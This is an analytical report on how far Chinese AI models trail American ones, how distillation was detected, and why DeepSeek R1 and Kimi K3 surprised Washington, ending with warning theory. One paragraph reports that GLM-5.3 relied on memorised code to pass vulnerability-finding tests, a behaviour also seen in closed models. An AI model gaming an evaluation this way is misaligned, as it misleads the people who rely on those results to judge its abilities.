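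American companies release models at intervals, so o3 also overshot Qwen's score. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, accounts for this by finding the American models just above and just below the Chinese one, which gives a range. One can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Trend lines smooth out lucky releases but can hide a real change of pace.

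All these lags measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. For early warning, it matters more how long China will take to match today's best American model. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, but Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The 11-month figure is a forecast and depends on estimated scores for both models.

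### Why the published figures differ

Careful published estimates of GLM-5.2's lag range from three to seven months, and they measure different abilities. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and got 3.4 months. CAISI's results give six months overall and four in hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model four months older on narrow hacking tasks, but only one seven months older on other cyber tests.

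The most cited estimates also differ in which models they compare and over what period:

- In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- On the same index, Epoch AI later put the average lag between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months.
- In October 2026 Epoch put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says this compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5.
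- In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months behind the best public closed models. He kept to one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index so that old and new scores would be comparable.
- Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, has put China six to nine months behind.

Epoch's January average includes years when Chinese developers trailed by more than a year, so it can stay at seven months even if the current lag is much shorter. Raschka's figure is for a single date. He also compared open with closed models, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because some open-weight models are American, such as Amazon's Ergo, and some Chinese models are closed.

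Lags also grow with time, even when nobody releases a new model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in early November, matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days before. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The same effect could explain why NIST put GLM-5.3 four months behind in hacking and Epoch later put it six or seven months behind. If the first American model at GLM-5.3's level came out in April, the lag was four months when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and six by mid-October.

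The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, about a third of its lag on Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is good. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's technology chief has described the report containing that figure as partly advocacy for open models.

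Chhabra's range is an executive's judgment, and nobody can recompute it without knowing which models and tests he had in mind. If he was counting American models that the public cannot use, his estimate should be higher than Raschka's. Anthropic staff, for example, gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

A small gap in scores does not imply a short lag. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench benchmark. DeepSeek scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The percentage does not show whether American developers took a month or a year to gain those 2.3 points.

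For most purposes, three to seven months is a fair summary of the lag between released models in the second half of 2026. The lag is more likely to be towards the higher end of that range on difficult tasks and private tests.

### What can push a score up or down

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 noted that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its own difficult mathematics test, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

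A model may also have memorised the answers. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The memorised code gave an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already made in others. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memorisation therefore inflates estimates of what models can do in general, but it shortens the measured lag only if Chinese models rely on it more than American ones.

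Distillation also raises scores, but a model trained on another's outputs really has the skills it shows in a test. The result is therefore a fair guide to the harm or good the model could do today, though it doesn't show that the developer could have reached that level alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did fairly well on the simpler hacking exercises and failed the most difficult ones. The results fit equally well with Moonshot having had less compute or put less effort into hacking.

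Weak test setups lower scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI also capped how much text a model could read and write per task, which may lower the scores of models that need long attempts. To check that it had installed GLM-5.2 properly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results. Even so, its score for GLM-5.2 on the Chrome exercises was 21 percent in early July and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later, so differences of a few points between models deserve little attention.

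In its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot buy. This is the right choice for comparing what two countries can build, but it exaggerates the gap between their models for an ordinary user or a criminal choosing between them.

Even a good test describes only the model tested. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety testing, so foreign governments first tested it at least two weeks after it was built. They do not know what Z.ai has built since. They could also lose access to new models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, foreign governments would lose their best evidence on Chinese capability just as Chinese leaders decided that the models were worth protecting.

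### What American companies see in their logs

A Chinese developer that distils an American model has to send it questions, and the American company keeps records of them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported, based on such records, that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so much of the traffic came through proxy services that resell it.

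Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. In some, the user asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Such answers are useful for training another model, and customers rarely request them thousands of times.

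These records can provide early warning because they concern a model still in training. Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Satellite images and published papers could not have shown which skills MiniMax was trying to improve that month, or how quickly it switched to the new Claude model.

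Several steps from the logs to a conclusion about Chinese capability are still inference:

| Question | What the logs show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the requests? | Accounts, addresses, payments and timing | Whether a company ordered the work, if staff or contractors used a reseller |
| What were they for? | The content and number of the questions | Whether the answers went into training, or staff were comparing products or writing code |
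| How much did they help? | Which skills the sender wanted | How good the new model would have been without them |

The third question matters most for a forecast, and the numbers alone are not enough to answer it. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain very little text compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but post-training needs far less data. DeepSeek improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most written by R1. The 150,000 exchanges, about a fifth as many, might noticeably improve one skill but could not account for a whole frontier model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have contributed much more.

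Each company's logs also cover only its own service. Anthropic cannot see what a Chinese developer asks OpenAI's models, and nobody keeps a central record of what people do with downloaded models.

Evidence in the finished model is weaker. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. That could be a trace of distillation, but the model could also have picked up the name from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web. scaling01 instead looked for a sudden acceleration in progress, and found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. scaling01 concedes that followers may simply find it easier to improve once others have shown how.

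The US government has since made similar accusations. The White House stepped up its complaints in late July 2026 and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint notice, which the House committee used in its own investigation. The committee reported in November that federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

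The federal investigators may have their own evidence, such as intercepted messages, and the House report has a classified annex. But the public cannot tell how far the notice and the report rely on the same company logs as Anthropic's account. If they mostly do, the three documents are closer to one source than to three. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, favours tighter controls on chip sales to China, and has not released the raw records. Its account may still be true, and the detail about timing and requests makes it fairly credible that large-scale extraction took place. The claim that "much of" China's progress depends on extraction needs stronger evidence, because it is about how much extraction improved the models.

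The House report also finds that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models, which complicates the allegations of theft. RedMonk notes that American developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service and do not accuse the Chinese companies of infringing copyright.

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, and the Chinese foreign ministry has called the American accusations groundless. DeepSeek gave the most specific reply, to reviewers of its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages that might include text written by other companies' models. The reply does not address Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

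Better defences might eventually show how much distillation matters. Anthropic described stronger ones in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' full reasoning from users. If Chinese developers depended heavily on copying, their lag should now grow. But the US government was tightening the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of compute. A longer lag in 2027 could be due to better defences, tighter chip rules or faster progress in the United States.

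## Three recent surprises: Huawei's 2023 chip, DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Since 2023, Chinese companies have released three products that senior Americans said they had not expected: Huawei's phone chip, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In each case, some of the evidence had been public for months, and a few specialists had read it correctly. The intelligence agencies' reports from those months are still classified, so the surprise in Washington does not show that the agencies missed the evidence.

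### Huawei's phone chip

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei put a new phone on sale without advance notice. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and reported within a week that SMIC had made the main processor with a 7-nanometre process. (The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) The US export controls of October 2022 were meant to keep Chinese factories from going below about 14 nanometres.

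A week after the phone went on sale, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said he needed more information about the chip before he could comment. On 19 September Raimondo told a House committee that the news had upset her and that the government had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

The evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at all was more than a year old. In July 2022 TechInsights had found one made by SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine. This was weaker evidence than it seems now, because a mining chip is simple and a factory can make one with a process too unreliable for phone chips. But in July 2023 Reuters reported that three research firms expected Huawei to start selling 5G phones again that year, using chips from SMIC. Engineers also knew that the older machines China already had could make 7-nanometre chips, because TSMC had used similar machines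 to make its first ones in 2018.

Fist (2025), a policy director at the Institute for Progress, told Congress that the phone had revealed a blind spot about Chinese manufacturing. Raimondo's remark suggests that even after the phone came out, officials could not tell how many of SMIC's chips failed. Taking a phone apart can show how its chip was made but not the factory's failure rate, and outsiders still disagree about SMIC's output. Huawei went on selling phones with SMIC processors, and by early 2024 it was again China's leading phone seller by one count. But its best phone of late 2024 still had a 7-nanometre chip, so the 2023 advance was real but did not start a rapid catch-up.

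### What DeepSeek had published

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. By the time R1 appeared, the company had been publishing models and papers for more than a year.

| Date | Public event | What a foreign reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese press profiles describe DeepSeek's aim of building general AI, and its parent's 10,000 or so Nvidia A100 chips | It had money, chips and ambition |
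| November 2023 | DeepSeek releases its first coding and language models | It could train competent models |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 at prices so low that Alibaba, Baidu and others cut theirs | Its models were unusually cheap to run, for reasons it explained in a paper |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a reasoning model, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview | It had largely reproduced the newest American advance |
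| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 with a long technical report | It had a strong general model to build on, trained with chips that Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and method | The reasoning model was finished |

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025, argues that the signs were there for anyone who knew where to look. It stresses press profiles that mentioned a 1,950-square-metre office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and also cites Hangzhou's subsidies for AI developers, worth up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year. These were poor indicators because many Chinese start-ups had flattering profiles and large offices, and the subsidies were open to every model developer in the city. An analyst who relied on them would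 have had a long list of companies and no reason to put DeepSeek at the top.

V2 and the November preview were much better evidence, because few companies anywhere could have produced them. The preview gave two months' notice of R1, and anyone could try it.

Some people outside China did notice. SemiAnalysis wrote about DeepSeek's capabilities several times before R1. In November 2024 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation of a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, under a headline that called the company the quiet giant leading China's AI race. The following month Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief and former chair of NSCAI, said on American television that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but China had caught up in the previous six months.

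### The shock in January 2025

Chinese officials had noticed too. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang heard from experts and business people. Donald Trump was inaugurated the same day, and for most of that week the only Americans who reacted to R1 were people who follow AI.

Within days, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company until then. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. According to The Cipher Brief, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed to be surprised, as did many leading American developers.

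DeepSeek had already published the cost figure that alarmed investors, $5.6 million, in its report on V3 a month earlier, and the market had hardly moved. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi attributes the shock to several things that happened to coincide. The app was free, well designed and showed users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hid. People overrated the model while it was new. DeepSeek released R1 just before a series of American models, so its relative position was at its best that week. In thezvi's view, it was clear within two weeks that American companies were still ahead.

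Nvidia's shares had recovered to a record high by the end of June 2025. Reasoning models turned out to need a great deal of computation each time someone used them, and demand for chips rose.

### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3 by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. In its report, DeepSeek said plainly that this figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on design, methods and data.

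The $5.6 million figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. A few days after the crash, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. Many articles also wrongly gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and later put the cost of that stage at $294,000.

DeepSeek's figure may well have been accurate, but many readers compared the rental cost of one training run with an American company's total spending. thezvi likens this to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food. A reader who knew how developers normally report training costs would have seen the mismatch at once, but investors and officials mostly read the figure in headlines that left out DeepSeek's own caveat.

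In a footnote to his testimony, Fist makes a fairer comparison, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about as well as V3 and had reportedly finished training around eight months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Claude, Anthropic would have needed about 20,000 H800s for three months, while DeepSeek needed about 2,000. V3 therefore cost roughly a tenth as much to train.

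Training costs were already falling across the industry. Fist cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year, which is a factor of about 2.5 over eight months (4^(8/12)). DeepSeek had cut costs by a factor of ten, so it was ahead of the trend by a factor of four, or about one extra year of normal progress. This result depends on an outside estimate for a model whose details are secret, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But it suggests that DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, and that its low cost did not show American companies had been wasting almost all their money.

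### Why Washington was surprised

The surprise could have happened in four ways: nobody collected the evidence, analysts misread it, their analysis did not reach officials, or officials disregarded it.

A complete lack of collection is the hardest explanation to believe. DeepSeek's papers and models were free to download, and The Cipher Brief cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But this use was not a collection effort, and perhaps none of the employees told an analyst. The Cipher Brief blames the agencies' priorities, because most of their collectors and analysts still worked on traditional security threats. This fits what CSET has found about American collection on science. But the article gives no figures for the staff or money assigned to Chinese AI, and it uses the case to argue for a larger intelligence centre on technology and economics.

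There is better evidence that people misread the information they had. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a failure of imagination among China watchers, who assumed that better AI always required better chips. They did not consider that Chinese engineers might get more out of the chips they had by writing software to suit them. American engineers had made a similar mistake about the Zero, a Japanese fighter plane. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower links between chips to comply with the export controls. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the traffic over these links. They also did much of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, which saves time and memory.

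Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame poor delivery of information to officials, who did not talk often enough to AI researchers. They say R1 did not shock most of those researchers, but their evidence is thin, since they cite only a discussion among Stanford faculty.

A conversation reported by The Washington Times (2025) complicates their argument. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the government, said her team had briefed senior officials, including staff of the National Security Council and the Energy Department, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. OpenAI told them it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and DeepSeek's R1 arrived about five months later. The officials therefore had an accurate forecast of when somebody would catch up. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. More frequent meetings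 with OpenAI would not have corrected an assumption that its own staff shared, although meetings with people who read DeepSeek's papers might have.

The hardest question to judge is whether officials ignored a good warning. The change of administration can't have helped, since many of those who heard OpenAI's estimate were about to leave their jobs. Schmidt's remark was a public warning of a kind, but he named no company or date. Nobody has produced a specific warning about DeepSeek that a senior official received and rejected.

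Fist, by contrast, told Congress that the government lacked people who had worked on the largest models and could quickly judge a foreign one. He noted that the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project, while many of the people who build the best AI models are in their twenties. Age is a crude measure of whether somebody can assess a model, but his main point is sound. It explains the confusion after R1 better than the lack of warning before it. As he says, Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account of what its model could do. CAISI did not publish a test of DeepSeek's models until September 2025, eight months after R1's release.

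The most likely explanation, on the public evidence, is that Americans inside and outside government underestimated what Chinese engineers could do with restricted chips, and that officials had few technical staff to correct them. The Cipher Brief concludes from officials' surprise that the agencies did initial research but gave no warning. That is plausible, but officials also say they are surprised when they have not read a warning or have forgotten it. There is no public record of what the agencies wrote about DeepSeek before January 2025 or who read it, so an intelligence failure remains unproven.

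### Expectations in June 2026

By 2026, Washington already knew that China could build strong models. Yet in June, Axios wrote in its article on the Five Eyes warning that China and Japan had gotten closer faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. If that is right, the agencies were still underestimating foreign developers 17 months after R1.

The evidence for this claim is weak. Officials did tell Axios that the rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency of the warning. But the statement about what agencies had anticipated is in Axios' own words, and Axios does not attribute it to any official or agency. Axios also does not report what the agencies had forecast. They might have expected China to be a year behind in June and found it six months behind, or been wrong by a few weeks.

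The Japanese example was Fugu Ultra, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that passes each task to whichever publicly available model suits it. Sakana said that Fugu Ultra matched Anthropic's Mythos, but the system relied largely on the work of American laboratories, so it does not show that Japan had learned to train frontier models. An agency tracking Japanese chips and training runs could have been right about both and still missed Fugu Ultra completely.

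The main Chinese example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was a stronger case, but its prominence that month was partly due to the US government. Axios noted that GLM-5.2 came second to Anthropic's Fable 5 in a web development ranking and was the best model people could actually use. Fable was unavailable because the Commerce Department had just put it under export controls and Anthropic had shut off access for everyone.

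### Signs of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had given more notice of K3 than DeepSeek had of R1:

- In October 2025 Moonshot published Kimi Linear, a fairly small model. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, it was a test of a new method for handling long texts, and K3 uses a modified version.
- In December 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) notes that CAISI cited Moonshot as evidence of the "growing depth" of China's AI industry.
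- On 31 December 2025 TechNode (2025) reported that Moonshot had raised $500 million. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said the money would buy chips to speed up the training of K3, with the aim of matching the world's best models in 2026.
- In March 2026 Yang spoke at Nvidia's annual conference in California. GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026) reports that he named the parts of a model he thought developers had to rebuild. Two of them, the attention mechanism and the residual connections, which carry information between a model's layers, were the main changes that Moonshot later announced in K3.

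An American analyst without a secret source could therefore have known, at least four months ahead, the model's name, the year, the company's goal, how it would pay for the chips and much of the design. The analyst would not have known how good K3 would be.

### Who predicted K3

Yang's goal came closest to a prediction, but founders raising money often promise to reach the frontier, and most do not get there. Nobody else seems to have published a dated forecast of K3's performance before its release. Afterwards, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that K3 was roughly where he would have expected. This may be true, but people tend to remember their expectations as closer to the outcome than they were.

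K3's first, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, as thezvi points out. An analyst who had extended that line to July would have predicted the score without knowing anything about Moonshot.

The surprise appears larger on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 calculated from trend lines that Chinese models should have been about 2.9 months behind, but K3 was only about 1.5 months behind. scaling01 left open whether this was a lasting change or one unusually good result.

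At least one group of specialists failed to anticipate Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that SemiAnalysis had written a week earlier that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." K3 still trailed the best American models, so it did not strictly refute this claim, but nobody who read the claim would have expected K3 within days. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, then said that Moonshot's small and talented team had made up for much of its lack of chips, and that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. SemiAnalysis had been among the few to take DeepSeek seriously early on, but one good call is little evidence of reliable foresight.

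How early K3 seemed depended on which estimate of China's lag a person believed. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Other estimates from that spring, summarised in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, ranged from three to seven months. K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, so it gave people who believed the second set of estimates no reason to be surprised, but a policymaker who had settled on 12 months was wrong by about seven months.

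### How Washington and the markets received it

The day after the release, Axios declared that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. It relied mainly on rankings from Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, which placed K3 first for designing web pages. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent that day. This was less than half its fall on the Monday after R1. Technology shares had already been falling, so K3 caused only part of the drop.

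Liu (2026) reports in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that Moonshot could not keep up with demand and suspended new subscriptions within two days. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Moonshot had already denied distillation. Most of the analysts Liu consulted doubted the charge, partly because Fable had come out only five weeks before K3 and had been hard to get for some of that time.

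Kratsios did not say when the government received this information, and its value for early warning depends on the date. If the government knew in June that Moonshot was using Fable to train a new model, some officials had notice of K3, and any surprise elsewhere in Washington arose because the warning was not passed on. If the information came from Anthropic after the release, it could only help to explain K3.

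The government assessed K3 much faster than it had assessed DeepSeek's models. Moonshot had not submitted K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review before release, thezvi notes, so American testers had no early access through that programme. But UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking tests on 23 July, a week after the release, compared with eight months for DeepSeek. By then specialists had become less impressed with the model. Semafor's *View* called the early technical verdict "meh", because K3 was poor at finding security flaws and used far more text than American models to complete a task.

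These tests gave officials evidence independent of Moonshot's own claims, which Fist had said they lacked in January 2025. They did not give anyone advance notice of K3, and the public record doesn't show that Washington had become better at anticipating new Chinese models, although it had become better at describing them.

### How much of the surprise lasted

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but ninth by mid-September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had released newer models.

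The timing of American releases had also helped K3 look good in July. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished stronger models but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. If so, the gap between the two countries' capabilities may have been wider than the gap between their released models.

This pattern will keep producing shocks that fade, because the measured lag grows between Chinese releases and shrinks suddenly with the next one. thezvi counts ten events between R1 and K3 that people treated, or could have treated, as another DeepSeek moment. Nine were Chinese releases, and the tenth was OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many people. An official surprised by all nine was probably comparing each new model with the previous Chinese one instead of with the trend.

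R1's more lasting effect was to end the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have since shown that DeepSeek was not a lucky exception, though DeepSeek itself lost ground. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 model eight months behind, about where Fist had put the company a year before.

The longest-lasting effect may be on who uses Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November 2026 that they were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. A company that built its software on K3 in August had little reason to replace it in September just because eight models then ranked higher. The committee compared the models' spread with that of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee had warned that the equipment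 threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Although the warning was public and came years before most of the damage, Congress still had to pay to remove the equipment.

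## How errors and gaps in coverage affect warning

Scholars of surprise attacks often find that somebody had given a warning beforehand, as with the Huawei and ZTE equipment. They disagree about why these warnings failed, and therefore about what would help.

### Theories of surprise

Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known account of how warning can fail in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She divided incoming information into signals, which point to what an enemy is going to do, and noise, which is irrelevant or points to something else. In October 1941 American officers read a decoded message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the location of ships in Pearl Harbor by area. Its importance was obvious after the attack, but at the time it was one of many messages, and Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans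 had plenty of relevant information but could not pick it out from the rest.

The historian David Kahn objected that better sorting could not have produced a warning, because no intercepted message had ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. He thought the Americans needed better collection. Six months after Pearl Harbor, Navy codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway, and when, and American carriers were waiting. Both accounts can apply to AI. DeepSeek's papers were public before R1, so the surprise at R1 fits Wohlstetter's explanation that the signs were available but missed. Kahn's explanation fits a model that a company has never released or mentioned.

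In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders, who often receive a warning but delay because it is uncertain and precautions are expensive. Earlier false alarms also make them sceptical. Israel called up reserves in May 1973 when Egypt seemed ready to attack, but no attack came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, Israeli leaders hesitated, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Betts had argued in 1978 that no reform could eliminate such failures, because agencies that warn more readily also raise more false alarms, and leaders then listen less. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that inquiries should examine why officials made no plans, because looking only for failures of warning lets officials avoid responsibility for doing nothing.

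Betts drew mainly on attacks that succeeded. Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), also examined attacks that defenders had prevented. He found that leaders tended to act when a warning was specific and they already took the danger seriously, and seldom acted on general warnings. Leaders look more reasonable in his account than in Betts's. An official who hears only that China is catching up in AI, for example, has little to act on.

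Michael Handel argued in *Intelligence and the Problem of Strategic Surprise* (1984) that deception makes Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise almost useless in practice. An enemy can plant a convincing false report, so an analyst has to treat true and false reports alike until events show which are true. Being more suspicious does not solve the problem, because it also leads the analyst to reject true reports.

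However, deception often fails. Langan Riekhof and Lin's example of the technique is Russia's disguise of its invasion force as a training exercise in early 2022, which American agencies saw through. Barton Whaley, another scholar of deception, thought that a false story always leaves inconsistencies, because the deceiver has to maintain it everywhere the analyst can check. A Chinese AI developer that wanted to look weaker than it was would have an easier task, because it could keep its best model to itself and would not need a false story. It could not look much stronger than it was for long, because foreigners would test the models it released.

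Robert Jervis studied how people fit new evidence into what they already believe, and often warned against mirror imaging. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he applied these ideas to Iraq. American analysts could not see why Saddam Hussein would obstruct weapons inspectors if he had nothing to hide. They gave too little thought to his wish to keep Iran guessing about his weapons.

Mirror imaging is often a good first guess, which complicates Jervis's advice. The pace of the American atomic bomb project, for example, was a good first guess at the pace of the Soviet one. An analyst who assumes that Chinese laboratories work nothing like American ones can justify any conclusion about them. Jervis thought that better reasoning about Iraq would have made the analysts less certain, but would probably not have led them to the right answer.

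### What a sighting is worth: an invented example

A calculation with invented numbers can show how errors and gaps should change what an agency believes. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one of several Chinese projects has a hidden model better than any the public can use. Suppose also that an indicator, such as a sudden rise in the number of chips a company rents abroad, appears in 60 percent of cases with such a model and 20 percent of cases without one.

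In 1,000 situations like this, 50 would involve a hidden leading model and 950 would not. The indicator would appear in 30 of the 50 and in 190 of the 950. Of the 220 sightings, only 30 would be right, so one sighting raises the chance of a hidden model from 5 percent to 13.6 percent. In symbols:

P(model | sighting) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.136

A second indicator with the same error rates, from an independent source, raises the chance to 32.1 percent. If the second report repeats the first, the chance stays at 13.6 percent. An analyst who mistakes a repeat for independent confirmation will give a figure more than twice as high as the evidence supports. This mistake is easy to make because repeats are rarely labelled. For example, the almost 100 American reports of Curveball's claims about Iraqi weapons all came from one man.

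Seeing no indicator is also evidence, but its strength depends on coverage. If the agency watches every project, it will see no indicator in 20 of the 50 situations with a hidden model and in 760 of the 950 without one. The chance of a hidden model then falls from 5 percent to 20/780, or 2.6 percent. If the agency watches only 60 percent of the candidate projects, it will catch 36 percent of hidden models (60 percent of those in the projects it watches) and miss 32 of the 50. If its false-alarm rate is still 20 percent, seeing no indicator lowers the chance only to 32/792, or 4.0 percent.

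The false-alarm rate might stay the same if most false leads came from well-known companies that the agency already watched. A sighting would then also be weaker evidence, raising the chance to only 8.7 percent. If false alarms fell in proportion to coverage, a sighting would again raise the chance to 13.6 percent, and silence would lower it to 3.7 percent.

An agency that does not account for its coverage gap will report 2.6 percent when it should report 4.0. It cannot find the mistake in its own files, because a project that nobody watches produces no reports. CSET's list of Chinese institutions to watch, for example, predated DeepSeek's founding.

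The agency also has to decide how much evidence to require before it warns anyone. In the next table, coverage is full and the indicators are independent, with the same error rates. The agency checks one, two or three indicators and warns only if all the ones it checks appear.

| Evidence required | Hidden models caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
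| One sighting | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
| Two sightings | 18 | 38 | 32.1% |
| Three sightings | 11 | 8 | 58.7% |

This is Betts's dilemma in numbers. The stricter the rule, the more believable the warnings and the more hidden models the agency misses.

### How much time a warning leaves

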